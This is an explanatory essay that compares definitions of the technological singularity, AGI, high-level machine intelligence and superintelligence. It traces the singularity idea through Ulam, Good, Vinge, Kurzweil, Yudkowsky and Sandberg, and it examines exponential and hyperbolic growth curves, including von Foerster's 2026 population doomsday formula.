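# The technological singularity and its rival names: AGI, high-level machine intelligence and superintelligence

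## What do the four terms mean, and why does the choice matter?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition after which machine intelligence, or technological change in general, exceeds human understanding or control. Some authors define it as a growth formula that reaches infinity at a finite date, and others as a point beyond which nobody can forecast, so the term means little unless the reader knows which definition an author is using. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer, and most discussions of it now also use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), high-level machine intelligence and superintelligence.

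Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most cognitive tasks roughly as well as humans. Definitions differ on which humans it must match and which tasks count.

The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys of researchers and means machines that can do human work at least as well as people. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

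A superintelligence, often called an artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a system that far exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. A program that beats every human at the board game Go but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence.

People often use these terms as if they named a single future event. Some say it is already here, including Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, who declared in July 2026 that humanity was in the singularity. Nobody can check that claim without first defining "singularity".

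AGI, HLMI and superintelligence all rest on a comparison with people, which is hard to make precise. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives three reasons: there is no standard set of tasks on which to compare a machine with a human, no agreed way to combine different abilities into one score, and no fixed budget of time or computing power. It concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That is probably stricter than everyday use requires, since a rough measure can still be useful if everyone uses the same one.

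People use "AGI" for very different levels of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The report equates this with the "Competent" level of an earlier Google DeepMind scale, but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes that level as requiring the median of *skilled* adults, which is a higher bar. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in its table of rival definitions one from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, under which AGI has to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

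Human-level AI (HLAI), an older and looser name, is often used interchangeably with AGI. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that this is a mistake because humans are not fully general intelligences. The paper opens by imagining a company that unveils a human-level AI and lets the reader try it. The machine fails at various tasks, and its makers explain that the failures are part of the specification because most people cannot do those tasks either. Most writers ignore this distinction and use "human-level" as a minimum, meaning that the machine is at least as good as a person and may be better at some tasks.

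### Three kinds of threshold

It helps to ask what sort of thing has to happen before a term applies.

A capability threshold concerns what a machine can do. A tester in a laboratory could check whether a machine has reached it by giving the machine and a sample of people the same tasks and comparing the results, even if no one outside the laboratory had heard of the machine.

A process threshold concerns how fast AI improves. The mechanism most authors have in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the research yields systems that run faster, run in greater numbers and may be more capable. Those systems then speed up the research again. If the loop is strong enough, the rate of growth keeps rising, which leads to an intelligence explosion.

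The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that used a simple measure of acceleration. It asked forecasters how likely AI was, within the next few years, to make six years' worth of advances (the amount it made from 2018 to 2024) in only two. The median answer was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists. For scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects, the forecasters' figure was still 18 percent. So they thought that even if AI passed this demanding threshold, in the field that matters most for the loop, the pace of progress would likely not triple.

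A consequence threshold concerns effects on the economy or on human control, such as machines taking over most paid work, or people losing the ability to correct or switch off the systems they depend on. A system's capabilities do not determine whether it will have such effects. Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI might transform society, but also that it might prove a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* explains why in economic terms. A general technology changes a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and gives rise to complementary inventions. This requires buyers and usually permission, which laboratory tests do not measure.

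| Term | Kind of threshold | What an observer would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Capability | How one system compares with people over a wide range of cognitive tasks |
| HLMI | Capability, with a condition on price | Whether machines could do every task better than human workers, and for less money |
| Superintelligence | Capability | Whether a system far exceeds people in virtually all domains |
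| Singularity | Process or consequence, sometimes both, depending on the author | How fast improvement is running, and whether people can still understand or steer it |

HLMI describes a capability rather than an economic consequence, although its definition includes a price condition. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive without anyone losing a job. The same instruction applies to a companion term in their survey, full automation of labour, which is the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Despite its name, full automation of labour requires only that such machines could be built.

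Examining a single machine could establish AGI, high-level machine intelligence or superintelligence, but not the singularity. A tester who knew everything about one system's abilities would still not know whether its successors were arriving at an accelerating rate or whether anyone still controlled them.

### Frontier models, benchmarks and uneven ability

Arguments about whether a threshold is near usually focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model from two years ago is an ordinary model now. Researchers compare models with one another, and sometimes with people, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

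Once the best models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer separates a good model from a better one, and researchers call it saturated. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and the Center for AI Safety built a set of 2,700 very hard academic questions because of this problem. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), the page that introduces the set, warns that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions but would not alone suggest AGI.

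Their caution is sound because the abilities of frontier models are uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, observe that these models reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. The popular name for this is jagged intelligence, a phrase that The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* traces to Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI. Karpathy contrasted it with human intelligence, in which knowledge and problem-solving skills tend to rise together from birth to adulthood. An examiner can therefore give a person a few hard questions and infer a good deal about how they would do on easy ones, but can't make the same inference about a frontier model.

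In November 2026, for example, Google launched a benchmark of 544 elementary questions in text and images (*We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). One sample question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The benchmark measures whether a model answers such questions, and slight variations on them, correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4 percent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). In the same year, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

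A score of 92.4 percent is fairly good, and Google reports significant progress over the preceding six months. It is also inviting the public to submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong, so later versions of the test may lean towards models' weaknesses. Still, a person who could do the mathematics would not normally have trouble with the neon sign. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, which relays results from Stanford University's survey of the field, gives an earlier example that includes a human score. The top model read analog clocks correctly 50.1 percent of the time, against 90.1 percent for people, though a Google model had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

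*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to profile a system's abilities instead of averaging them into one score. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. Testers would give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then calculate the share of people the system outperforms in each faculty. This produces ten separate scores, so a system could rank near the top on nine faculties and near the bottom on the tenth.

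### One machine, two verdicts

Suppose a company builds exactly that system, called M. On nine of the ten faculties, M beats 95 percent of the human sample, and in most fields it works at the level of a good specialist. On learning, it beats only 20 percent. After a year in the same job, it is no better than it was in the first week. M has no body. A market analysis that a human analyst would write for $100 costs $800 in computing when M writes it. With M's help, AI is progressing at about the same pace as the year before.

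Nora and Tom have read the full test results and accept every figure. Nora uses the definition of Genewein and colleagues, whose standard is the median human on most cognitive tasks. M far exceeds that standard, so she says AGI has arrived. Tom uses the survey definition of HLMI, under which machines must do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. He says HLMI has not arrived, because M cannot install the electrical wiring in a new house (one of the tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues) and is eight times too expensive for the analyst's work.

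More testing will not settle Nora and Tom's disagreement, because they already agree about M. They could argue indefinitely if both said only "it" to mean the great change everyone has been talking about. Once each names a definition, they have nothing left to argue about, because M is an AGI in Nora's sense and falls short of HLMI in Tom's.

Nora's own allies might also disagree with her. Someone who wants AGI to reach the human median on all ten faculties will point to M's weakness in learning and agree with Tom's verdict, though for a different reason. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with even one faculty below the median to struggle in at least some real-world settings, and M plausibly would in any job that people master by doing it.

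A change in the facts can also alter one verdict without altering the other. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, a figure they describe as conservative. At that rate, M's $800 analysis would cost $200 after one year and $50 after two, half the human price. M would then meet Tom's price condition for that task without having become any more intelligent. If M instead turned out to be unusually good at AI research, and the pace of progress tripled, that would meet a process threshold even though M still could not wire a house or learn on the job.

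The choice of term affects forecasts and could affect the law. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast date for full automation of labour was about seventy years later than the date for HLMI, although the two definitions are nearly identical. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that would halt the creation of superintelligence beyond human control until a new federal department existed to oversee such work. Under such a law, M's owners would want to know which definition a court would apply. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at outperforming large groups of human experts, which M cannot do. But they add that a system at the level of a single human expert across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, and M nearly fits that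 description.

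## What have its main authors meant by the singularity?

"Singularity" has the most varied definitions of the four terms. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature and noted that many writers use several at once. The best-known meanings come from a few texts, which are worth reading closely because later summaries have credited some of their authors with tidier views than they held.

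### Von Neumann and Ulam

The earliest text that later authors usually cite is *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living as they had.

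Ulam reports nothing else of the conversation. He paraphrases it, gives no date, and doesn't say which of the two men used the word "singularity". He mentions neither machines nor intelligence. Just before this he quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, so the subject seems to have been the future of civilisation in general. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function behaves wildly, but Ulam gives no function or formula.

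Ulam gives a reason to be careful with von Neumann's forecasts. He judged most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about the fighting itself, to be "amazingly correct". But after the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

In Ulam's sentence, the singularity is a break in human history caused by technology as a whole. This is a consequence threshold, because any inventions would count if they meant that human life could no longer go on in its familiar form.

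### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Seven years later, the British statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

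Good added that after the first ultraintelligent machine people would never have to invent anything else, but only on the condition that it was obedient enough to explain how they could control it. Vinge (1993) quotes the full sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Sandberg stops the quotation just before the proviso, which makes Good sound more confident about the outcome than he was.

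For Good, the decisive event is the construction of the first ultraintelligent machine, one that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. This is a higher capability threshold than that of Genewein and colleagues, whose AGI need only match the median human on most cognitive tasks. In Good's account, building the machine begins a process in which people are no longer needed as inventors. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

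Good said little about what would come afterwards. He expected the first machine to rely on vast artificial neural circuitry, but machines would design its successors, and he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The idea that people cannot see past the arrival of a superior intelligence therefore dates from at least 1965, although readers now associate it mainly with Vinge.

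### Vinge's superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, raised the subject in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. In March 1993 he presented a full essay on it at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In the abstract, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after.

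Vinge describes four ways in which this could happen:

- Researchers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with the people using it, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

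All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. A colleague had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years, so that the forecast date could not keep moving later, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years in his abstract ended in 2023, but the range he gave has not yet ended.

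Vinge predicted when the singularity would come, but it is less clear what he meant by it. In his comment on Ulam's sentence, he writes that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhumanity, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. A few pages later, he calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence. When he explains why the word fits, he gives a third description, of a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

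So Vinge's essay describes a capability (a mind above the human level), a process (minds producing better minds at a rising rate) and a consequence (the failure of all the methods people use to forecast). He could treat them together because he expected each to follow almost immediately from the one before. He supports this with a comparison to evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because they can test most changes only by living or dying with them. Humans can imagine "what if" cases, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would, he argues, open a gap as large as the one between humans and the lower animals.

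If one of these links failed, Vinge's usage would not settle whether the singularity had happened. For example, a machine might be cleverer than any person but find its own successors so hard to design that progress hardly sped up. This would be superhuman intelligence without runaway progress, and Vinge's essay could be quoted to support either calling it the singularity or denying that it was.

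Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. If the human brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, or if philosophers such as John Searle were right to doubt that machines could think, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. People would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up", and the period would probably look like a golden age as well as an end to progress. Most authors on the subject offer less of a test than this. Continued hardware progress wouldn't confirm his prediction, however, because hardware could keep improving for decades without setting off a runaway.

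### Kurzweil's period of transformation

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, did more than anyone else to popularize the term. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, defines the singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed. He expected it to change everything from business models to death.

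The definition describes a period in which rapid change transforms people's lives, without specifying a machine or a level of intelligence. Kurzweil nevertheless dated the singularity to around 2045 and called it a "rupture in the fabric of human history", according to Eden, Moor and colleagues in the 2012 essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*.

Kurzweil bases the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Sandberg describes it, an evolutionary process uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. When a process becomes more effective, people also put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself increases. Any single approach, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects a new one to replace it and the overall trend to continue. He regards technology as a continuation of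 biological evolution.

Other people had drawn such curves long before. Eden and colleagues trace the practice to the American writer Henry Adams, who proposed a law of acceleration in 1904 and suggested measuring progress by how much coal a society burns. Adams later used his formulas to calculate that the critical point would come in about 2025. The editors find this date remarkably close to modern forecasts. But it is hard to see the match as support for those forecasts, because a curve fitted to coal use can't be used to predict when computers will reach a given level, and the similar dates may be a coincidence.

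Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029, before the singularity. By then, he expects a machine to pass a demanding form of the Turing test, in which judges question it in writing and can't tell it from a person. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both 2029 and his 2045 date for the singularity. The subtitle changed from *When Humans Transcend Biology* to *When We Merge with AI*, and people merging with machines is central to what he expects in 2045.

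Kurzweil expects machines to reach human-level intelligence in 2029 but dates the singularity to 2045, so he uses the word very differently from Vinge. Vinge had little doubt that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. If Kurzweil is right about 2029 and Vinge is right about the next step, the singularity in Vinge's sense would come in the early 2030s, more than a decade before the singularity in Kurzweil's. The two men could therefore agree on every development and still give different dates for the singularity.

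### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, tried to separate the ideas that people had been mixing. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, he divided discussions of the singularity into three schools and gave a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim for each.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one school "accelerating change" and names Kurzweil as its main advocate. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, but people expect too little of it because they assume the future will bring about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The school's strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

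The event horizon school is named after the boundary around a black hole. Nothing inside that boundary can reach an outside observer. Yudkowsky assigns Vinge to this school. The core claim is that humans have produced all technological progress so far, that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will be different in kind from most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. You would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move, and by the same reasoning you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do.

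Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that significantly improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong version of the claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. With an average of only 0.9, an initial improvement would produce a chain of about ten in total and then stop. If the average is above one, the chain keeps growing until it meets a physical limit, and by then it has produced minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones.

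The three core claims fit together well. Accelerating technology could produce a mind above the human level, that mind could improve itself, and the result could be very strange. But the strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky shows with the example of someone who predicts the technology of 2099 using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If AI passes the human level well before then, the forecaster is claiming to know what minds far superior to their own will have done with computer hardware, which the strong event horizon claim rules out. The forecaster is also assuming that progress will continue at the pace set by human engineers, whereas under the strong explosion claim it jumps to the much faster pace of electronics.

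The event horizon and the explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. Someone who says that the chain reaction will surge upwards and produce superintelligence before it reaches physical limits is predicting what happens after machines pass the human level. There are no grounds for that prediction if the future beyond that level is absolutely unpredictable.

These conflicts begin only once a mind above the human level exists. Until then, a forecaster can trust smooth curves without contradicting either of the other schools. Vinge did this when he used the trend in hardware to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, and he claimed that his models would fail after that. Kurzweil's prediction that machines will equal people in 2029 also concerns the period before that point. His 2045 date is more open to objection because it falls sixteen years later. To defend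 it, he has to hold that the curves stay smooth while machines at or above the human level do more and more of the work.

The chess example also makes the strong event horizon claim look more convincing than it is. A spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat an amateur. Similarly, people might be unable to foresee how a superior intelligence would reach a goal, yet be fairly sure that it would.

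Vinge probably did not hold the strong claim that the future after the singularity is absolutely unpredictable, because he made guesses about it. He did write that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that he had only analogies to offer for the months after the event. But he also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in some deeper way. (He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight.) He thought that reflecting on strong superhumanity gave the best available guesses about the world after the singularity. He expected its inhabitants to communicate at widely varying speeds, including some far beyond speech or writing, and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

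Yudkowsky's essay also credits Vinge with coining the word, but Vinge himself quotes Ulam's obituary of von Neumann and notes that von Neumann had already used it. Vinge may have been the first to use it for the creation of superhuman intelligence, which is probably what Yudkowsky meant.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg accepts that most usage falls into three major groups close to Yudkowsky's, and traces the grouping to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998. His own list is longer because it includes meanings that Yudkowsky set aside:

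- **Accelerating change:** technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- **Self-improving technology:** better technology makes it quicker to develop the next technology.
- **Intelligence explosion:** smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
- **Emergence of superintelligence:** someone creates an intelligence greater than the human kind.
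- **Prediction horizon:** rapid change, or superhuman intelligence, makes the future impossible to predict from what people know now.
- **Phase transition:** the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when artificial or posthuman minds succeed humanity.
- **Complexity disaster:** growing interconnection brings growing rewards and growing instability, until a crisis changes how the whole system behaves.
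- **Inflexion point:** growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts slowing down.
- **Infinite progress:** the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date.

Some of these meanings are nearly opposites. If the singularity is an inflexion point, progress slows after it, whereas an intelligence explosion is supposed to make progress faster. Yudkowsky refused to count the inflexion point as a school of thought. He complained that its proponents only offered a definition and did not argue that anything followed from it, though he did not object to the curve itself.

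Sandberg doubts that anyone, except possibly the physicist Frank Tipler, finds infinite progress plausible, though the word "singularity" suggests it. He regrets that many people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. That objection may apply to a particular growth formula, but not to Good's or Vinge's ideas, which don't require any quantity to become infinite.

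One meaning on the list, the emergence of superintelligence, depends only on how capable a machine is. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, defined the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Under that definition, tests on one machine could show whether the singularity had happened.

Two authors who use "singularity" in the same sense can still picture different events. Sandberg notes that a singularity may be local, with one system or a small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing together. It may also run on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. "Intelligence explosion" could therefore describe an event inside one laboratory over a weekend or one that spreads across the world economy over fifty years.

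Some critics had already proposed dropping the word "singularity" because of this kind of confusion, and specialists have partly done so. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, the term is used inconsistently and is no longer common among researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions. Company leaders and journalists still use it freely.

### Machines or enhanced humans?

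Eden and colleagues argue that "singularity hypotheses" refers to two very different scenarios, distinguished by who becomes superintelligent. In one, software improves itself through an intelligence explosion, and artificial minds surpass people. In the other, people use technology to amplify their own abilities until a posthuman race emerges, free of ageing, disease and present mental limits.

Some authors define the singularity only in terms of machines, leaving out human enhancement. In a chapter in the same collection, for example, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole.

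Authors who expect a posthuman singularity disagree about how much of the human body would survive it. The philosopher David Pearce argues that our successors will keep a biological core, and describes people as organic robots about to rewrite their own genetic code. Others expect researchers to copy a person's brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to function as a mind. Such a copy would be hard to classify as either a machine or an enhanced human, because it would run on a computer, as an AI does, but start with a particular person's memories and character.

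The earlier texts do not divide neatly along this line either. The editors cite Vinge's essay as an example of the machine scenario, but two of his four routes improve human minds, which he thought was very likely a much easier road than pure AI. Yudkowsky's core argument for an intelligence explosion uses the example of people with brain-computer interfaces, who he suggests would probably use their improved intelligence to design better interfaces. His loop requires something that can redesign itself, whether it started out as a person or a program.

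Eden and colleagues think that all accounts of the singularity, despite their differences, share two ideas, acceleration and discontinuity. Something speeds up, and then a break or turning point follows. They use these two ideas to test whether a text is about the singularity. The test fits most of the literature, but Sandberg describes a case that fails it, in which observers would experience a sudden break although nothing had accelerated. In his example, machine intelligence starts far below the human level and improves by the same amount every year. For a long time people hardly notice, because all the machines look equally stupid to them. Then, within a few years, the machines cross the fairly narrow range between a dull person and a brilliant one and move beyond it.

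Many advocates do share a form of argument, which Eden and colleagues call the Argument from Acceleration. They reason that technological progress has been accelerating for a long time and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades. If it does, they argue, the results will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies, so such a transformation is likely. Critics have mostly disputed that the acceleration will continue. Theodore Modis, for example, maintains that technological progress always levels off after a period of apparent acceleration. Others reject the inference from fast progress to radical transformation, which they see as an old apocalyptic hope in technical language.

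Both the argument and the objections concern accelerating change. They matter much less to Good's claim, which depends on whether anyone can build a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Such a machine could still appear even if progress slowed for fifty years first.

The main definitions differ on whether the essential event is the creation of a superhuman mind or a transformation of human life. If a laboratory built a machine that met Good's description and locked it away unused, Good's decisive event would have occurred, and so would the superhumanity that Vinge called essential. The definitions of Ulam and Kurzweil would not yet be met, because human life would not have changed. If ordinary inventions instead transformed daily life beyond recognition within ten years, and no mind rose above the human level, that would satisfy the wording of Ulam and of Kurzweil. It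 would not meet Good's description, which requires an ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge explicitly denied that technological riches of this kind amount to a singularity.

| Author | Year | Decisive event | Kind of threshold | Part played by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam, recalling a conversation with von Neumann | 1958 | Human affairs can no longer continue in their known form | Consequence | Unstated; technology in general drives the change |
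| Good | 1965 | Someone builds the first ultraintelligent machine | Capability, which starts a process | They build the first machine and need invent nothing more |
| Vinge | 1993 | Technology creates an intelligence greater than the human kind | Capability, with a process and a consequence close behind | They build the new minds, or become them |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Change becomes so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly | Process and consequence | They merge with their technology |
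| Yudkowsky, for the intelligence explosion | 2007 | Each gain in intelligence triggers more than one further gain | Process | They start the loop, and may be the minds it improves |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | 2012 | Human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity as a whole | Process that ends in a capability | They create the human-level AI |
| Eden and colleagues, for the posthuman scenario | 2012 | Enhancement produces a posthuman race | Capability and consequence | They, or their descendants, become the superior intelligence |

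## Does any growth curve contain a real singularity?

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value. Some growth formulas have one at a definite date, but most curves people draw for technology do not, including the exponential ones behind Kurzweil's forecasts.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its speed of growth is proportional to its size. As an equation, this is dx/dt = kx, where x is the quantity, dx/dt is its speed of growth and k is a constant. The solution is x = x₀eᵏᵗ, where x₀ is the starting value. If x starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, x doubles about every seven years. It reaches 2.7 after ten years and about 22,000 after a hundred, and it is still finite at any later time.

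An exponential curve also looks the same from every point on it. Another ten years always multiplies x by 2.7, whether x starts at 1 or a million. The "knee" where the line seems to turn sharply upwards depends on the scale of the axes. If we shift the plotted period fifty years later and rescale the vertical axis to fit, the knee moves fifty years later too.

In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, the speed is proportional to the square of the size, so dx/dt = kx². The percentage growth rate is then kx, which rises as x rises. Dividing both sides of the equation by x² and integrating gives 1/x = 1/x₀ − kt. The right-hand side falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, when x becomes infinite. With the same starting numbers as before, x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which becomes infinite in year 10.

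| Year | Exponential (dx/dt = 0.1x) | Hyperbolic (dx/dt = 0.1x²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | Infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The formula gives −10 for year 11. No population or economy can be infinite or negative, so anything that grows this way must stop following the curve before year 10.

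*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) combines both kinds of growth in one equation, dy/dt = sy¹⁺ᴮ, where s is a constant and B measures how strongly the size of y raises its growth rate. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and follows the hyperbola in the table if B is 1. For any B above 0, y reaches infinity at a finite date, which comes later when B is smaller. With the table's starting numbers, that takes 20 years if B is 0.5 and 100 years if B is 0.1.

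Growth can also speed up forever without reaching infinity. In a double exponential, the growth rate grows exponentially. In the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, for example, each number is the square of the one before. The terms grow without limit, but each one is finite. Roodman notes that a 1988 model of population and technology by the economist Ronald Lee produces curves of this type, which have no singularity. Evidence that growth is accelerating is therefore not enough to show that a curve has one.

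### The population formula for 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is about human population. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. In many species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. The paper suggested that because humans communicate and cooperate, a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself. In their model, the growth rate therefore rises with the number of people.

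They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

where N is the population and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 percent. The decimal 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, which was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke in Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and points out that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way.

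These are the formula's values at the start of three years:

| Year | Years left | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 billion | About 3 billion |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 billion | About 6 billion |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 billion | Just under 8 billion |

The formula's population figure was slightly too low for 1960, more than half a billion too high for 2000, and more than three times too high for 2020. When the date arrived, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

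Accounts of when the fit broke range from the 1960s to the 1990s, partly because they measure different things. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993. The mathematician Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the actual population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. Umpleby's 1987 update in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But Shendruk (2026) says in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that world population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the original paper came out. The total population was above the curve in 1960 and took about three decades to fall below it.

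The growth rate is a better test than the total, because a hyperbola requires the rate to keep rising. The formula implies growth of about 1.5 percent a year in 1960 and 14 percent in 2020, but the actual rate around 2020 was about 1 percent. The break in the pattern was visible in the growth rate well before it was visible in the total.

The population trend broke because people had fewer children. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted a decline like this. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* recounts that they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism named after the thermostat, which might include heavy taxes on families with more than two children. They calculated that a stable population would require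 about half the birth rate of 1960 and expected this to be extraordinarily difficult to achieve. The birth rate has since fallen by roughly half, which Cohen attributes to people choosing smaller families.

The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Tiroler Tageszeitung also cites, considers the mathematics sound but thinks it was a mistake to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law.

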